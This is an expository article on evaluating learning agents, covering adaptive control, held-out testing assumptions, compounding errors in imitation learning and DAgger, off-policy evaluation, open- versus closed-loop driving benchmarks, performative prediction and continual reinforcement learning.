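# Evaluating Learning Agents in Changing and Adversarial Environments

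## Learning agents, fixed automation and offline classifiers

A learning agent is a system that acts on its surroundings, observes what follows, and changes its later behaviour in response. Examples include some flight controllers that retune themselves in the air and chat assistants that keep notes on their users. Evaluating such a system means estimating from tests how it will behave in use. The standard method in machine learning is to try the finished system on examples it has not encountered before and count its mistakes. A learning agent breaks the assumptions behind this method because it influences what it encounters next and may have changed a month after the test. The surroundings can also change, and sometimes they contain an opponent who studies the agent and reacts to it.

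Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves its choices by trial and reward. An *agent* is a system that chooses actions. Its *environment* is everything outside it, which returns observations and *feedback*, often as a single number called the reward. A *policy* is the rule the agent uses to choose its next action from what it has observed, and a *learning rule* determines how experience changes the policy.

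Abel, Precup and colleagues (2023), in *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning*, write these ideas as functions of the history, meaning the full sequence of actions and observations so far:

$$e : \mathcal{H} \times \mathcal{A} \to \Delta(\mathcal{O}), \qquad \lambda : \mathcal{H} \to \Delta(\mathcal{A}), \qquad \sigma : \mathcal{H} \to \Lambda_B$$

The environment $e$ takes a history and a new action and gives a probability for each possible observation. The agent $\lambda$ takes a history and gives a probability for each possible action. The learning rule $\sigma$ takes a history and selects one policy from a set $\Lambda_B$, called a basis. For a neural network, the basis could be every possible setting of its weights, the numbers adjusted during training. Gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the error, is then a learning rule over that basis.

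The function $\lambda$ never changes, even for an agent that learns constantly, because it takes the whole past as input. Learning instead changes which member of the basis the agent currently behaves like. Whether a system learns therefore depends partly on the basis an observer picks. Engineers had encountered the same difficulty half a century earlier.

### Three kinds of system

An *offline classifier* sorts inputs into categories. Take one that reads handwritten digits. Its developers train it on labelled images, fix it, and put it to work. It receives an image, puts out a digit, and receives the next image, which would have been the same whatever the answer. (Nobody's handwriting changes because a machine misread a 7.)

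*Fixed automation* influences its own inputs. For example, a thermostat might drive a heat pump that can warm or cool a house. At each step, the thermostat measures how far the house is below the target temperature and commands half that amount of warming. If the walls leak no heat, a shortfall of 8 degrees becomes 4, then 2, then 1. This is a *closed loop*, meaning that the system's outputs affect its later inputs. IEEE's *Closed Loop Systems* describes the usual form, in which the controller acts on the difference between the measured output and the desired value. Control engineers call the house and pump together the *plant*, and the factor of one half the *gain*.

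The thermostat's gain stays where the manufacturer set it, so the thermostat responds to the thousandth cold morning exactly as it did to the first. An autopilot with constant gains is fixed in the same way. *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (Annaswamy and Fradkov, 2021) traces the early work on adaptive control in the 1950s to the limits of such autopilots, because fast aircraft operate in a wide range of conditions and constant gains may suit only a small part of that range.

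The thermostat becomes a *learning agent*, though a very crude one, if it also reverses the sign of the gain whenever the shortfall has grown since the last step. The controller now has two loops. In the first, the temperature determines the command, which then affects the temperature. The second adjusts the gain based on the results. Bernhardsson and Åström draw adaptive controllers this way in *Adaptive Control*, with a regular feedback loop and a loop that adjusts the parameters. According to Annaswamy and Fradkov, Drenick and Shahbender had similarly defined an adaptive system in 1957 as one that monitors its own performance and adjusts its parameters to improve it.

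### Why a held-out test works for the classifier

The developers of the digit reader set aside some labelled images before training and count the mistakes on those. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, treats this split between training and test data as the simple trick that all of machine learning depends on. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) uses Hardt's phrase "iron rule" for the custom that grew out of it, in which researchers accept a new algorithm largely because it beats the best previous score.

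The trick has a short justification. Call the classifier $f$, and let the loss $\ell$ be 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct answer. The quantity of interest is $R(f)$, the probability of a mistake on a future image. The test yields the average over $n$ held-out images:

$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(y_i, f(x_i)\big)$$

If each test image comes from the same distribution as the future images, and the developers settled on $f$ without using the test images, then every term in the sum has expected value $R(f)$, and so does the average. If the images are also independent of one another, Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the average can stray:

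$$\Pr\big(|\hat{R}(f) - R(f)| > \varepsilon\big) \le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$$

With 10,000 test images, the chance that the measured error rate differs from the true rate by more than two percentage points is below one in a thousand. This result doesn't depend on how the classifier works internally, so the method applies equally well to a network with billions of weights and a five-line program.

This argument relies on three assumptions. The first, *independent cases*, makes the average converge quickly. Suppose the 10,000 images came from only 100 people, and the classifier reads either all of a person's digits correctly or none of them. The test then has effectively 100 cases, and for a two-point margin the inequality gives a bound of about 1.8, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1. The second, *the same distribution later*, lets the test score predict future performance.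 Without it, the score still describes performance on images like the test images, but the classifier's users may write differently. The third, *an unchanged system*, ensures that the $f$ in use is the $f$ that was tested.

Only the last of these holds for the thermostat. Each temperature depends on earlier commands, so successive readings are not independent. Their distribution also depends on the thermostat itself, since a good one produces very few readings from cold rooms. An evaluator can partly fix this by counting a whole run as one case, such as a winter day in a randomly chosen house. The thermostat is the same at the end of each day as at the start, so the days can serve as independent trials of one system.

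Even that repair fails for the learning agent, because the controller starts the second day with whatever changes the first day made to its gain. Resetting it every morning would make the days independent again, but the test would then measure an agent with at most one day's experience, while the buyer gets one with a year's.

### A controller that chooses controllers

In *Adaptive Control Theory*, an article for the *Encyclopaedia of Linguistics, Information and Control*, Gaines (1969) considers a designer who has no single controller that is satisfactory in every condition of the environment, but has a set of controllers that includes at least one satisfactory controller for each condition. An adaptive controller automates the choice among them. Its lower level connects to the environment and carries out a control policy, which is a mapping from inputs to outputs. Its upper level selects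 the policy. In the learning thermostat, the set contains two controllers, one with a gain of plus one half and the other with a gain of minus one half.

The upper level can choose a policy in two ways. In what Gaines called "open-loop adaption", it identifies the condition of the environment and applies the policy that the designer assigned to that condition. For example, a thermostat could read the pump's wiring from a sensor and set its gain accordingly. It would adapt quickly, but it would depend on both the sensor and the designer's assignment being right. In "closed-loop adaption", the upper level measures how well its present and past policies have performed and uses the results to choose the next one. Gaines thought the strongest approach combined the two, using open-loop adaption to respond quickly to expected changes and closed-loop adaption to check that the response works.

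The two-level picture does not specify what counts as a policy, a weakness Gaines himself pointed out. If "policy" means a constant level of heating, an ordinary thermostat switches policy whenever its output changes, so it qualifies as adaptive. Gaines concluded that "adaptive" describes a relation between a controller, the system it controls and the purpose that a designer or observer assigns, and that every controller is adaptive from some point of view. Abel and colleagues later proved a similar result. For any agent in any environment, there are infinitely many bases that do not contain the agent but whose members it can be seen as switching between.

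Gaines thought this freedom in defining "adaptive" made the idea useful in design rather than empty, because one generation's adaptive controllers become the next generation's plain control policies. On this account, much of the early controversy arose because engineers had different classes of policy in mind and did not notice. Once they agree on the policies and the tasks, they can test by experiment whether a controller adapts.

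### Reversing the sign

Gaines separates the cases with an experiment that reverses the sign of the input. A simple servo, a motor that corrects its position in proportion to its error, then oscillates because every correction pushes it the wrong way. A person tracking a target with a control stick adapts by reversing the direction of their movements in less than half a second.

The heat pump allows the same test. Wire it backwards, so that a command to warm cools the house by the same amount, and follow the shortfall in degrees:

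| Controller and pump | Start | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed thermostat, normal pump | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Learning thermostat, normal pump | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Fixed thermostat, reversed pump | 8 | 12 | 18 | 27 |
| Learning thermostat, reversed pump | 8 | 12 | 6 | 3 |

In a calculation this simple, the error keeps growing instead of oscillating, but the fixed controller fails to recover either way. No number of tests on the normal pump would distinguish the two controllers. Something similar happens with language-model agents that carry out tasks through the command line. *When Successful Strategies Fail* (2026) takes a solution that worked, finds an assumption about the environment that it depended on, and changes the environment so that the assumption no longer holds. The task remains solvable, but the agent is not told about the change. All the models did worse,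 and higher scores on the original tasks did not reliably predict better adaptation. Telling the agents about the change recovered a substantial part of the loss, which suggests that much of the difficulty was in noticing it.

A learning thermostat that passes the reversal test can still do worse than a fixed one when a disturbance is temporary. Suppose the pump is working normally, the shortfall starts at 4 degrees, and a gust through an open window cools the room by 5 degrees during the first step. Both controllers then have a shortfall of 7. The fixed controller reduces it to 3.5 and then 1.75. The learning controller reverses its gain because the shortfall grew, which raises the shortfall to 10.5, then reverses the gain again and reduces the shortfall to 5.25. The upper level that lets the controller recover from a real change also lets a passing disturbance do lasting harm.

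The half-second figure for humans goes back to Young, Green and colleagues (1964), in *Adaptive Dynamic Response Characteristics of the Human Operator in Simple Manual Control*, who suddenly changed the gain or polarity of the device their subjects were steering. According to van Ham (2021), in *Adaptive Manual Control*, those subjects had trained on the different gains and knew that changes would come, and they took two to five seconds to adapt fully. Half a second is therefore the time a practised and forewarned operator takes to make a first correction. In van Ham's own experiment, six people had to press a button when they noticed a change. Their steering adapted almost at once, but some pressed the button 40 or 50 seconds late. Having to steer and press with the same hand may explain part of that delay, but the result is still a reason to score an adapting system on what it does rather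 than what it reports.

Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, ran a text-based test similar to the reversal test. People and language models saw nonsense words such as "baf" and "teq", answered left or right, and were told what they had earned. At unannounced moments, the correct answer for every word flipped. A subject that infers the flip can switch all its answers after one mistake, while one that relearns word by word must get each word wrong first. In the sessions that showed such inference, accuracy fell to nearly zero at the flip, then rose on the next trial to over 90% for people and about 80% for models. Those percentages overstate both groups' performance because the researchers sorted the sessions by accuracy on that same trial. The frequency of such sessions is more informative, and they were much more common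 among people than among the models, which dated from late 2025 or before. Among the models with downloadable weights, larger ones showed the inference more often.

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world in a different way. In one of the paper's examples, someone has altered a heater so that it cools the room. The existing thermostat does not adapt, so by this definition it is not an agent. Neither, in general, is a policy that developers trained with reinforcement learning and then froze. In the broader usage of the term, both are agents that do not learn. But designers who knew about the altered heater would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat together with the process that created it does count as an agent. Fixed automation therefore also adapts, but through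 its engineers, who can test each new version before they release it, whereas a learning agent adapts within the product after the test.

### Four levels of learning after release

Language-model systems do not fall neatly on one side of this line. Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, sort them by where experience leaves its mark:

| Level | What carries experience forward | How long it lasts | Example |
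|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | Nothing | No time at all | A language model that answers each query separately, without earlier messages |
| In-context | The text of the current session | Until the session ends | ChatGPT using a correction from earlier in the same conversation |
| Storage-based | An external store the system can write to | Across sessions | ChatGPT's memory of past conversations |
| Parameter-based | The model's weights or other parameters | Across sessions | Nested Learning, a research method that changes weights in response to experience |

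In their notation, the system has an internal state $z_{s,t}$ after turn $t$ of session $s$, and it draws its answer to an input $x$ from the distribution $p(\cdot \mid z_{s,t}, x)$. A frozen system's state stays at $z_{0,0}$, so the distribution of answers to a given question is the same for every user at any time. At the other levels, this distribution can vary. The levels can also combine, as in an assistant that has both a running conversation and a memory. Pacchiardi and colleagues leave out new versions from the developer and one-off fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) because they study adaptation that happens by itself, and someone has to make these changes deliberately.

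A system can learn even when its model's weights are fixed, so the term *frozen* applies only when the whole system stays fixed. *Continual Enterprise World Model Discovery in Dynamic Systems* (2026) describes an agent that learns how business software behaves while its language model is never updated. The agent changes a field in a record and checks whether anything else changes. If a new quantity on an order line also alters the total, the agent writes a rule with a condition and an effect, which it may later refine or retire. All the learning is stored in these rules, so checking that the weights stayed the same would not detect it.

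Whether in-context learning changes a model's policy depends on what counts as the input. If the input is the entire conversation, the model is one fixed function from conversations to replies, whereas if it is only the latest message, the model's behaviour changes from turn to turn. Both descriptions are correct, but a test made of single questions examines the system only at the start of a conversation. The level at which a system learns also determines how an evaluator can restore the version that was tested. In-context learning requires only a new session, a storage-based system needs its store emptied or restored, and a parameter-based system needs a saved copy of its weights. Pacchiardi and colleagues object that evaluators currently test a system at release and assume it will stay the same. They want evaluators to follow its behavioural trajectory, which is the path of its capabilities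 and tendencies as it learns.

Weight changes after release were still largely a research matter when they wrote, but laboratory work shows one way a test can miss the effects of such changes. In *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (2026), copies of a language model first went through a task in which reward either did or did not depend on their own answers. Only their weights carried over to the next stage, where the experimenters trained them on a new task with 32 small updates. The training used several target sequences, including the reverse of the one that had earned the reward, so that the experimenters could distinguish relearning from learning in general. Whether a copy's answers had controlled its reward affected how it learned the new task. A test that only scores present answers does not measure this change in how a model responds to further training.

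## Why recorded data does not predict performance in the loop

Freezing a policy ensures that the evaluator tests the same system that people will use, but the policy's actions still determine its later inputs. Suppose a company records a human driver and trains a model to copy the human's steering, which is called imitation learning. On recorded frames held back from training, the model picks the human's action 99% of the time. Those frames were all recorded where the human had steered the car. When the model drives, its first mistake may put the car half a metre too close to the kerb, where the human never drove, and the 99% figure doesn't measure how well the model steers from there.

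### How errors compound

Let the drive last 100 steps, with a 1% chance of a mistake at each step while the car is on course. Assume, pessimistically, that the car never gets back on course after a mistake. The chance of a clean run is then $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%. The chance of being off course at step $t$ is $1 - 0.99^t$, so the expected number of steps off course is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{100}\left(1-0.99^{t}\right)\approx 37$$

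(The two figures match only because 1% of 100 is one. Over 200 steps, the chance of a clean run is 13% and the car spends about 114 steps off course.)

A longer run gives the car more chances to make a mistake and leaves more steps to be affected by each one. Both effects are roughly proportional to the length of the run, so while mistakes are rare, the expected number of steps off course grows roughly with the square of that length. The car spends an average of 0.53 steps off course over 10 steps and 1.97 over 20, nearly four times as many. Multiplying the recorded error rate by the number of steps would predict 0.1 and 0.2.

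Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved a general limit of this kind, which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate as

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon$$

Here $J$ is the expected total cost of a run of $T$ steps, with a cost between 0 and 1 at each step. The expert's policy is $\pi^*$, and $\varepsilon$ is the probability that the learner $\pi$ chooses a different action from the expert, measured in the states that the expert visits. In the example, $T^2\varepsilon$ is 100, so the limit excludes no possible extra cost. But in some problems the extra cost does grow quadratically with $T$, so the limit has the right form for the worst case.

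Many tasks are more forgiving. Suppose that a car that is off course has some fixed chance of getting back at each step:

| Chance of getting back, per step | Accuracy on recorded frames | Chance of a run with no mistake | Expected steps off course, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99% | 37% | 37 |
| 10% | 99% | 37% | 8.4 |
| 50% | 99% | 37% | 1.9 |

The recorded frames contain no off-course states, so testing on them gives all three cars the same score, even though one spends about twenty times as long off course as another.

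### Collecting data under the learner's own policy

Ross and Bagnell's limit uses the error rate in the expert's states. Ross and colleagues also give one that uses the error rate in the states the learner itself reaches:

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\varepsilon$$

The quantity $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can recover within a few steps, $u$ is a small constant and the extra cost grows only in proportion to $T$. If the wrong action sends the car over a cliff, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the extra cost can again grow quadratically. A car may therefore fail to recover because recovery is impossible or because its training contained no examples of it, and more training can fix only the second problem.

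They do so with DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. First the expert drives, and a model learns from the record. Then the model drives, and the expert labels each state the model reaches with the action the expert would have taken. A new model trains on all the data collected so far, and the cycle repeats. After enough rounds, at least one of the resulting policies satisfies the second limit, up to a constant, with $\varepsilon$ replaced by the error of the best single policy on all the data. The proof assumes a strongly convex loss, which neural networks generally don't have, so the evidence for DAgger in modern driving models is mostly experimental.

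In one of the original DAgger experiments, a simple linear controller steered a kart in the racing game Super Tux Kart, on a track that floats in space. Extra laps by the human expert did not reduce the number of falls, because the laps were nearly alike and contained few recoveries. With DAgger, which added one lap of data per round, the kart stopped falling after 15 rounds. In Super Mario Bros., the expert always jumped well before an obstacle, so a model trained only on the expert's play often got stuck against one.

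The gain was smaller in a handwriting task, where the model identified words letter by letter and used its previous prediction to help identify the next letter. Training with the correct previous letter gave 83.6% accuracy, and DAgger raised that to 85.5%. The model's own output was only a small part of its input, so its mistakes had less effect on its next input.

### Estimating a new policy from old logs

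Agreement with an expert is only a stand-in for how well a policy does. Off-policy evaluation aims directly at the total reward a new policy would earn, using records that a different policy produced. The standard method is importance weighting, which counts a record more heavily if the new policy was more likely than the old one to produce it. *Low Variance Off-policy Evaluation with State-based Importance Sampling* (2022) gives the weight of a record of $H$ steps as

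$$w = \prod_{t=1}^{H} \frac{\pi_e(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

where $\pi_e$ is the policy under evaluation, $\pi_b$ is the policy that made the record, and $a_t$ and $s_t$ are the action and state at step $t$. The estimate is the average of weight times total reward over all records.

The probability of a whole record is the product of the policy's probabilities of acting as it did and the environment's probabilities of responding as it did. The environment's probabilities are the same under the old and new policies, so they cancel in the ratio, and the evaluator needs no model of the environment. The estimate is right on average as long as the old policy has some chance of taking every action that the new one might take.

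An estimate that is right on average can still be far off over a long horizon. Suppose the old policy chose between two actions with equal probability at each step, and the new policy is deterministic. The chance that a 20-step record matches the new policy's choices at every step is $2^{-20}$, or about one in a million. A matching record gets a weight of 1,048,576, and every other record gets zero. With a million records, there is a 39% chance that none match, which makes the estimate zero however good the new policy is. If the new policy always earns the same reward, one match gives an estimate about 5% too high, and two matches give more than double the true value.

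Refinements offer limited help. *Using Options and Covariance Testing for Long Horizon Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2017) proves that the squared error can still grow as $2^H$ when each reward is weighted only by the actions that came before it. Dividing by the sum of the weights makes the estimate more stable but adds some bias, and it can still require exponentially many records. Liu, Bacon and Brunskill (2019), in *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling*, found that weighting each reward only by earlier actions does not always reduce the variance.

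*Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (2018) replaces the long product with a ratio of how often the two policies visit each state. The evaluator has to estimate that ratio, usually without knowing how the environment moves from state to state. For a learning agent, the state would also have to include whatever the agent has learned so far, which makes the ratio even harder to estimate.

Importance weighting works much better when the new policy is close to the old one. If the old policy takes the new one's action 99% of the time, 82% of 20-step records and 37% of 100-step records match the new policy at every step.

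A nonstationary environment, one whose response to the same action changes over time, causes a different kind of failure. The environment's terms cancel only if it still responds as it did when the old policy made the records. In the heat pump example from the previous section, logs from before someone wired the pump backwards show the house warming after every command to warm. Reweighting them can't reveal that the same command now cools the house, because the weights contain only the probabilities of actions. A correction would need the ratio of new to old response probabilities, and an evaluator who knew that would already know what had changed. This is true whether the change came from outside or from the agent's own actions. Collecting more of the old logs only makes the estimate more precise for the old environment.

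### Driving tests in open and closed loop

Driving researchers have directly compared open-loop and closed-loop tests. In an *open-loop* test, a model plans a path from a recorded frame and a program scores the plan, but the model never receives the view from where the plan would have taken the car. In a *closed-loop* test, a simulator moves the car and gives the model the view from the new position. The main open-loop benchmark, NAVSIM, scores a four-second plan on collisions, staying on the road, progress and other criteria. Recent closed-loop simulators such as HUGSIM, AlpaSim and Odyssey reconstruct real streets from driving recordings.

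*LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested six released driving models on 269 turns from those three simulators. For the four models with comparable NAVSIM results, 86–95% of plans succeeded on NAVSIM's recorded frames of turns. In closed loop, the same models passed between 9% and 68% of turns, depending on the model and the simulator, even though the rule for passing was more lenient. A replay of the human drives passed 88–100% of turns. Some of the models' shortfall in closed loop comes from unfamiliar simulators, since models did best on the one their developers had used. Collisions with traffic explain few of the failures, since the car hit no other vehicle in nine out of ten failed turns.

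Gao and colleagues used AlpaSim to isolate the effect of the car's own driving. They checked whether a model called garage planned to be within a metre-wide corridor around the human's path two seconds later. Inside junctions, its plans missed the corridor in 2–3% of frames when they started from the human's positions, and in 12% when garage drove itself.

The researchers then turned the car by 4 degrees at the entrance to the junctions, which made three models fail between a fifth and a third of the turns they otherwise passed. Shifting the car sideways by 5 centimetres had almost no effect. They also reran 71 failed turns, rotating each plan to cancel the car's current heading error. The car completed 36 of these turns, compared with 3 when the rotations were the same size but in random directions. The cars were failing to correct small heading errors, but the direction of the error that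 mattered differed between models, so there may be more than one cause.

They also trained their own model, starting from the lane-keeping model in openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system. Training on human driving logs raised its pass rate on AlpaSim turns from 19% to 51%, and a further stage based on DAgger raised it to 76%. Without the samples from the model's own driving, the pass rate was 9 to 15 percentage points lower on each of the three simulators, including the two it had never trained on.

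Training the model to recover after the car was deliberately pushed off course worked less well. The model handled 23 of 27 pushes, compared with 14 for a control trained for equally long. But it did no better than the control on turns it drove by itself, and it did worse on HUGSIM. These results fit Ross and colleagues' argument that the useful training states are the ones the policy actually reaches, although the comparison relied on a single control run.

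An overlapping team, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Lao Siji*, report overall scores for several of the same models. Higher is better in every column:

| Model | NAVSIM (open loop) | AlpaSim (closed loop) | Odyssey (closed loop) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DrivoR | 93.7 | 0.349 | 24.4 |
| WA-JEPA | 91.7 | 0.331 | 36.2 |
| AutoVLA | 89.5 | 0.185 | 13.6 |
| garage | 88.6 | 0.774 | 55.2 |
| Lao Siji | 88.5 | 0.907 | 49.4 |
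| openpilot, as shipped | 82.0 | 0.377 | 11.2 |

The top five are within about five points of each other on NAVSIM, yet their AlpaSim scores range from 0.185 to 0.907. The comparison is not quite fair, because garage and Lao Siji had trained on scenes from AlpaSim's data source. They also lead on Odyssey, which neither trained on directly. However, garage received points from the recorded route, and many Odyssey routes overlap with Lao Siji's training logs.

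*Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the simulators' artificial images could explain the poor closed-loop results. A planner trained only on real images scored 62.3 on real frames and 61.0 on artificial versions of the same views, but 44.2 on artificial views from positions around the human's path four seconds later. Most of the drop came from the new situations rather than from the rendering.

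### When recorded data ranks systems correctly

There are still good reasons to test on recorded data. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) points out that real-world testing is expensive, can be dangerous and can't be repeated exactly. Simulation avoids the danger, but it is slow and can be noisy. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) puts the variation between runs of the same model at about 5 points on Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark with computer-game graphics. A recorded test is cheap, uses real images and gives nearly the same result every time.

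Whether testing on recorded data ranks systems correctly depends heavily on the measure. The older measure, displacement error, is the average distance between the planned path and the human's. It penalises safe alternative routes as well as bad ones. Across 83 planners, Cao and colleagues found almost no relation between displacement error and closed-loop score. Wang and colleagues found no significant relation across seven models. They reported a rank correlation of −0.36, but the figures in their table give about −0.14.

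NAVSIM's measure predicts closed-loop performance much better. Across eight models, Wang and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.90 with Bench2Drive scores, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The main exception was SafeDrive, which came third on NAVSIM but fifth in closed loop, despite having the best collision score of the eight. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to overcautious driving, which Bench2Drive penalises more heavily. Some recorded tests can't detect such caution at all. *WorkIng* (2026), a benchmark for highway work zones, notes that a replay fixes the car's progress in advance, so a planner can't trade progress against safety.

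Cao and colleagues got closer still to closed-loop results by adding a second stage to the recorded test. They prepared artificial views around the place the human had reached after four seconds, had the planner plan again from each, and gave more weight to views near the end of its first plan. The test then explained 0.8 of the variation in closed-loop scores, up from 0.7, with 13 calls to the planner per scenario instead of 80. The planners received the true positions of other road users, so the result leaves out errors in reading camera images.

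Open-loop scores also agreed better with closed-loop results when *NAVSIM* (2024) cut the closed-loop runs from 15 seconds to 4, as one would expect if errors compound.

Tests on recorded data are more trustworthy for comparing versions of one system than for comparing different designs. Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, trained a family of models at the driverless-car company Waymo on about 447,000 hours of driving. As they used more computing power for training, the models made smaller prediction errors on recorded data and failed less often in 30-second closed-loop simulations. They suggest that earlier studies found less agreement between the two measures because those studies compared models that differed in design and training objective as well as in quality. Their definition of failure may have contributed to the agreement they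 found, because it included making much more or much less progress than the human driver and so partly rewarded imitation.

Even within one design, a better score on recorded data can accompany worse driving. *iPad* (2025) compared 20 saved versions of a driving model and found that those with better progress scores on recorded data tended to drive better in closed-loop tests, but those with better collision scores tended to drive worse. One possible reason is that the other cars in the recorded test followed their original paths whatever the model did, whereas real drivers react.

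Closed-loop scores need checking too. *Comfortably Stuck* (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues, 2026) found that Bench2Drive's default controller sometimes overrode a model's steering and steered towards the next point on the route instead. On a ten-route subset, turning this off cut the driving score of the model UniAD from 53.42 to 19.76 but barely changed that of another model, VAD. With the default controller, a program that used no sensor data and drove towards the route points at a constant speed scored 48.57. Wang and colleagues' correlation relies on scores from the same benchmark. UniAD was already last in both of their rankings, so correcting its score would not change the result, but nobody has reported this check for the other seven models.

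## Changing environments and the standard to measure against

A closed-loop simulator responds to a given steering command in the same way on every run, but on real roads the response changes as tyres wear, councils dig up junctions, and other drivers learn how readily a driverless car gives way. To score a learning agent in these conditions, an evaluator needs a way to describe how much the environment has changed and a standard for how well any agent could have done in it. Researchers disagree about both, and the disagreements are connected because the most common standard depends on how the evaluator describes the change.

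### Where change comes from

Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, argue that an agent which still receives a reward signal after release should keep learning from it. They name four sources of change. The agent's own actions can alter what comes next, as when a recommendation system shifts its users' tastes. Outside dynamics change with the seasons, ageing hardware or new regulations. Goals change when the people in charge revise what they want to reward. Lastly, the agent meets novelty, meaning sequences of events that its training did not contain, including rare disasters that it may wrongly treat as impossible. (An earlier review, Khetarpal, Riemer and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning*, sorted problems by which parts change and what drives the change.)

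An environment is usually called nonstationary if its response to the same action changes. Only the outside dynamics fit this definition neatly. A new goal can change the reward and leave every observation the same. A situation can also be new to an agent without any change in the environment. For example, the first snow is new to a car that trained in summer, even if it snows on that road every January.

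Whether an agent's own actions make its environment nonstationary depends on what the observer includes in the description of the environment. The same burst of heat leaves a warm house at a different temperature from a cold one, but the house still counts as stationary because the description includes its temperature. A user's taste is harder to measure, so a shift in taste looks like a change in the environment. In Abel and colleagues' notation, the environment $e$ takes the whole history as its input, so $e$ itself never changes. The environment appears to change only when the observer describes it using less than the full history.

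### When a prediction changes its target

There is an exact theory of change that comes from a system's own output, at least for systems that make predictions. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, give the example of a bank that charges a higher interest rate to applicants it considers likely to default, which makes them more likely to default. The theory represents this influence with a *distribution map* $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$, the distribution of data that appears while a model with parameters $\theta$ is in use. There are then two ways for a model to be the best one:

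$$\theta_{PS} = \arg\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{Z\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta_{PS})}\,\ell(Z;\theta), \qquad \theta_{PO} = \arg\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{Z\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta)}\,\ell(Z;\theta)$$

A *performatively stable* model, $\theta_{PS}$, has the lowest loss of any model on the data that results from deploying $\theta_{PS}$, so retraining on that data returns the same model. A *performatively optimal* model, $\theta_{PO}$, has the lowest loss when each model is evaluated on the data that results from its own deployment.

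Perdomo and colleagues distinguish the two with a biased-coin example that can be applied to the bank. Applicants are either a riskier type, $X=+1$, or a safer type, $X=-1$. The model forecasts a default probability of $\tfrac12+\theta X$, and the true probability is $\tfrac12+\mu X+\varepsilon\theta X$, where $\varepsilon$ is the strength of the forecast's influence. If $\mu$ and $\varepsilon$ are both 0.2, 70% of the riskier type default while the bank forecasts 50% for everyone. When the bank retrains and forecasts 70% for the riskier type, 74% of them default. When it retrains again and forecasts 74%, 74.8% default. With further retraining, the forecast and the default rate for this type both settle at 75%.

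| Model | $\theta$ | Forecast for riskier type | Share who then default | Mean squared error in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted to the original data | 0.20 | 70% | 74% | 0.194 |
| Stable, $\mu/(1-\varepsilon)$ | 0.25 | 75% | 75% | 0.188 |
| Optimal, $\mu/(1-2\varepsilon)$ | 0.33 | 83% | 77% | 0.183 |

The optimal model has the lowest error even though its forecasts are off by nearly seven points. Its exaggerated forecasts push outcomes towards the extremes, which makes the outcomes easier to predict. Here, the forecasts drive more of the riskier applicants into default. A low error after release may therefore partly reflect a model's power over the people it makes predictions about.

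Repeated retraining doesn't always converge. Perdomo and colleagues proved that it converges to a unique stable model if the loss is smooth and strongly convex and the data respond weakly enough to the model. The exact condition is $\varepsilon < \gamma/\beta$, where $\varepsilon$ limits how far the distribution moves per unit change in the parameters, $\gamma$ measures the curvature of the loss and $\beta$ its smoothness. If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never converge. One of their counterexamples could describe a traffic forecast where drivers avoid a road if the forecast chance of a jam is 50% or more and crowd onto it otherwise. Retraining then alternates between forecasting a certain jam and forecasting no jam, and the forecast is wrong every day. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) extends the definition of stability to random mixtures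 of models and gives a result for such mixtures that holds for any distribution map.

The original theory assumes that the map stays fixed, so releasing the same model in two years must produce the same data in both. This excludes seasonal changes and tastes that drift slowly under a single recommendation model. In *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) survey later extensions and classify problems by how much information is available about the map. An evaluator who has only data from before release has very little of this information.

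### Problems in which the best agents never stop learning

Abel and colleagues define *continual reinforcement learning* as the class of problems in which none of the best agents ever stops learning. The definition does not require any particular change in the environment. Formally, an agent stops learning if, after some history, it behaves forever like one fixed member of the basis, the set of policies it chooses from.

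Abel and colleagues give the example of an agent moving around a grid whose walls and rewards come from one of ten hidden layouts. At each step, the layout has a one in a thousand chance of switching. Each layout has its own best policy, so an agent that settles on any fixed policy will eventually be using the wrong one. The researchers compared two versions of Q-learning, a standard algorithm, over 250 runs. The version that kept adjusting at a constant rate received more reward per step than the one whose adjustments shrank to zero.

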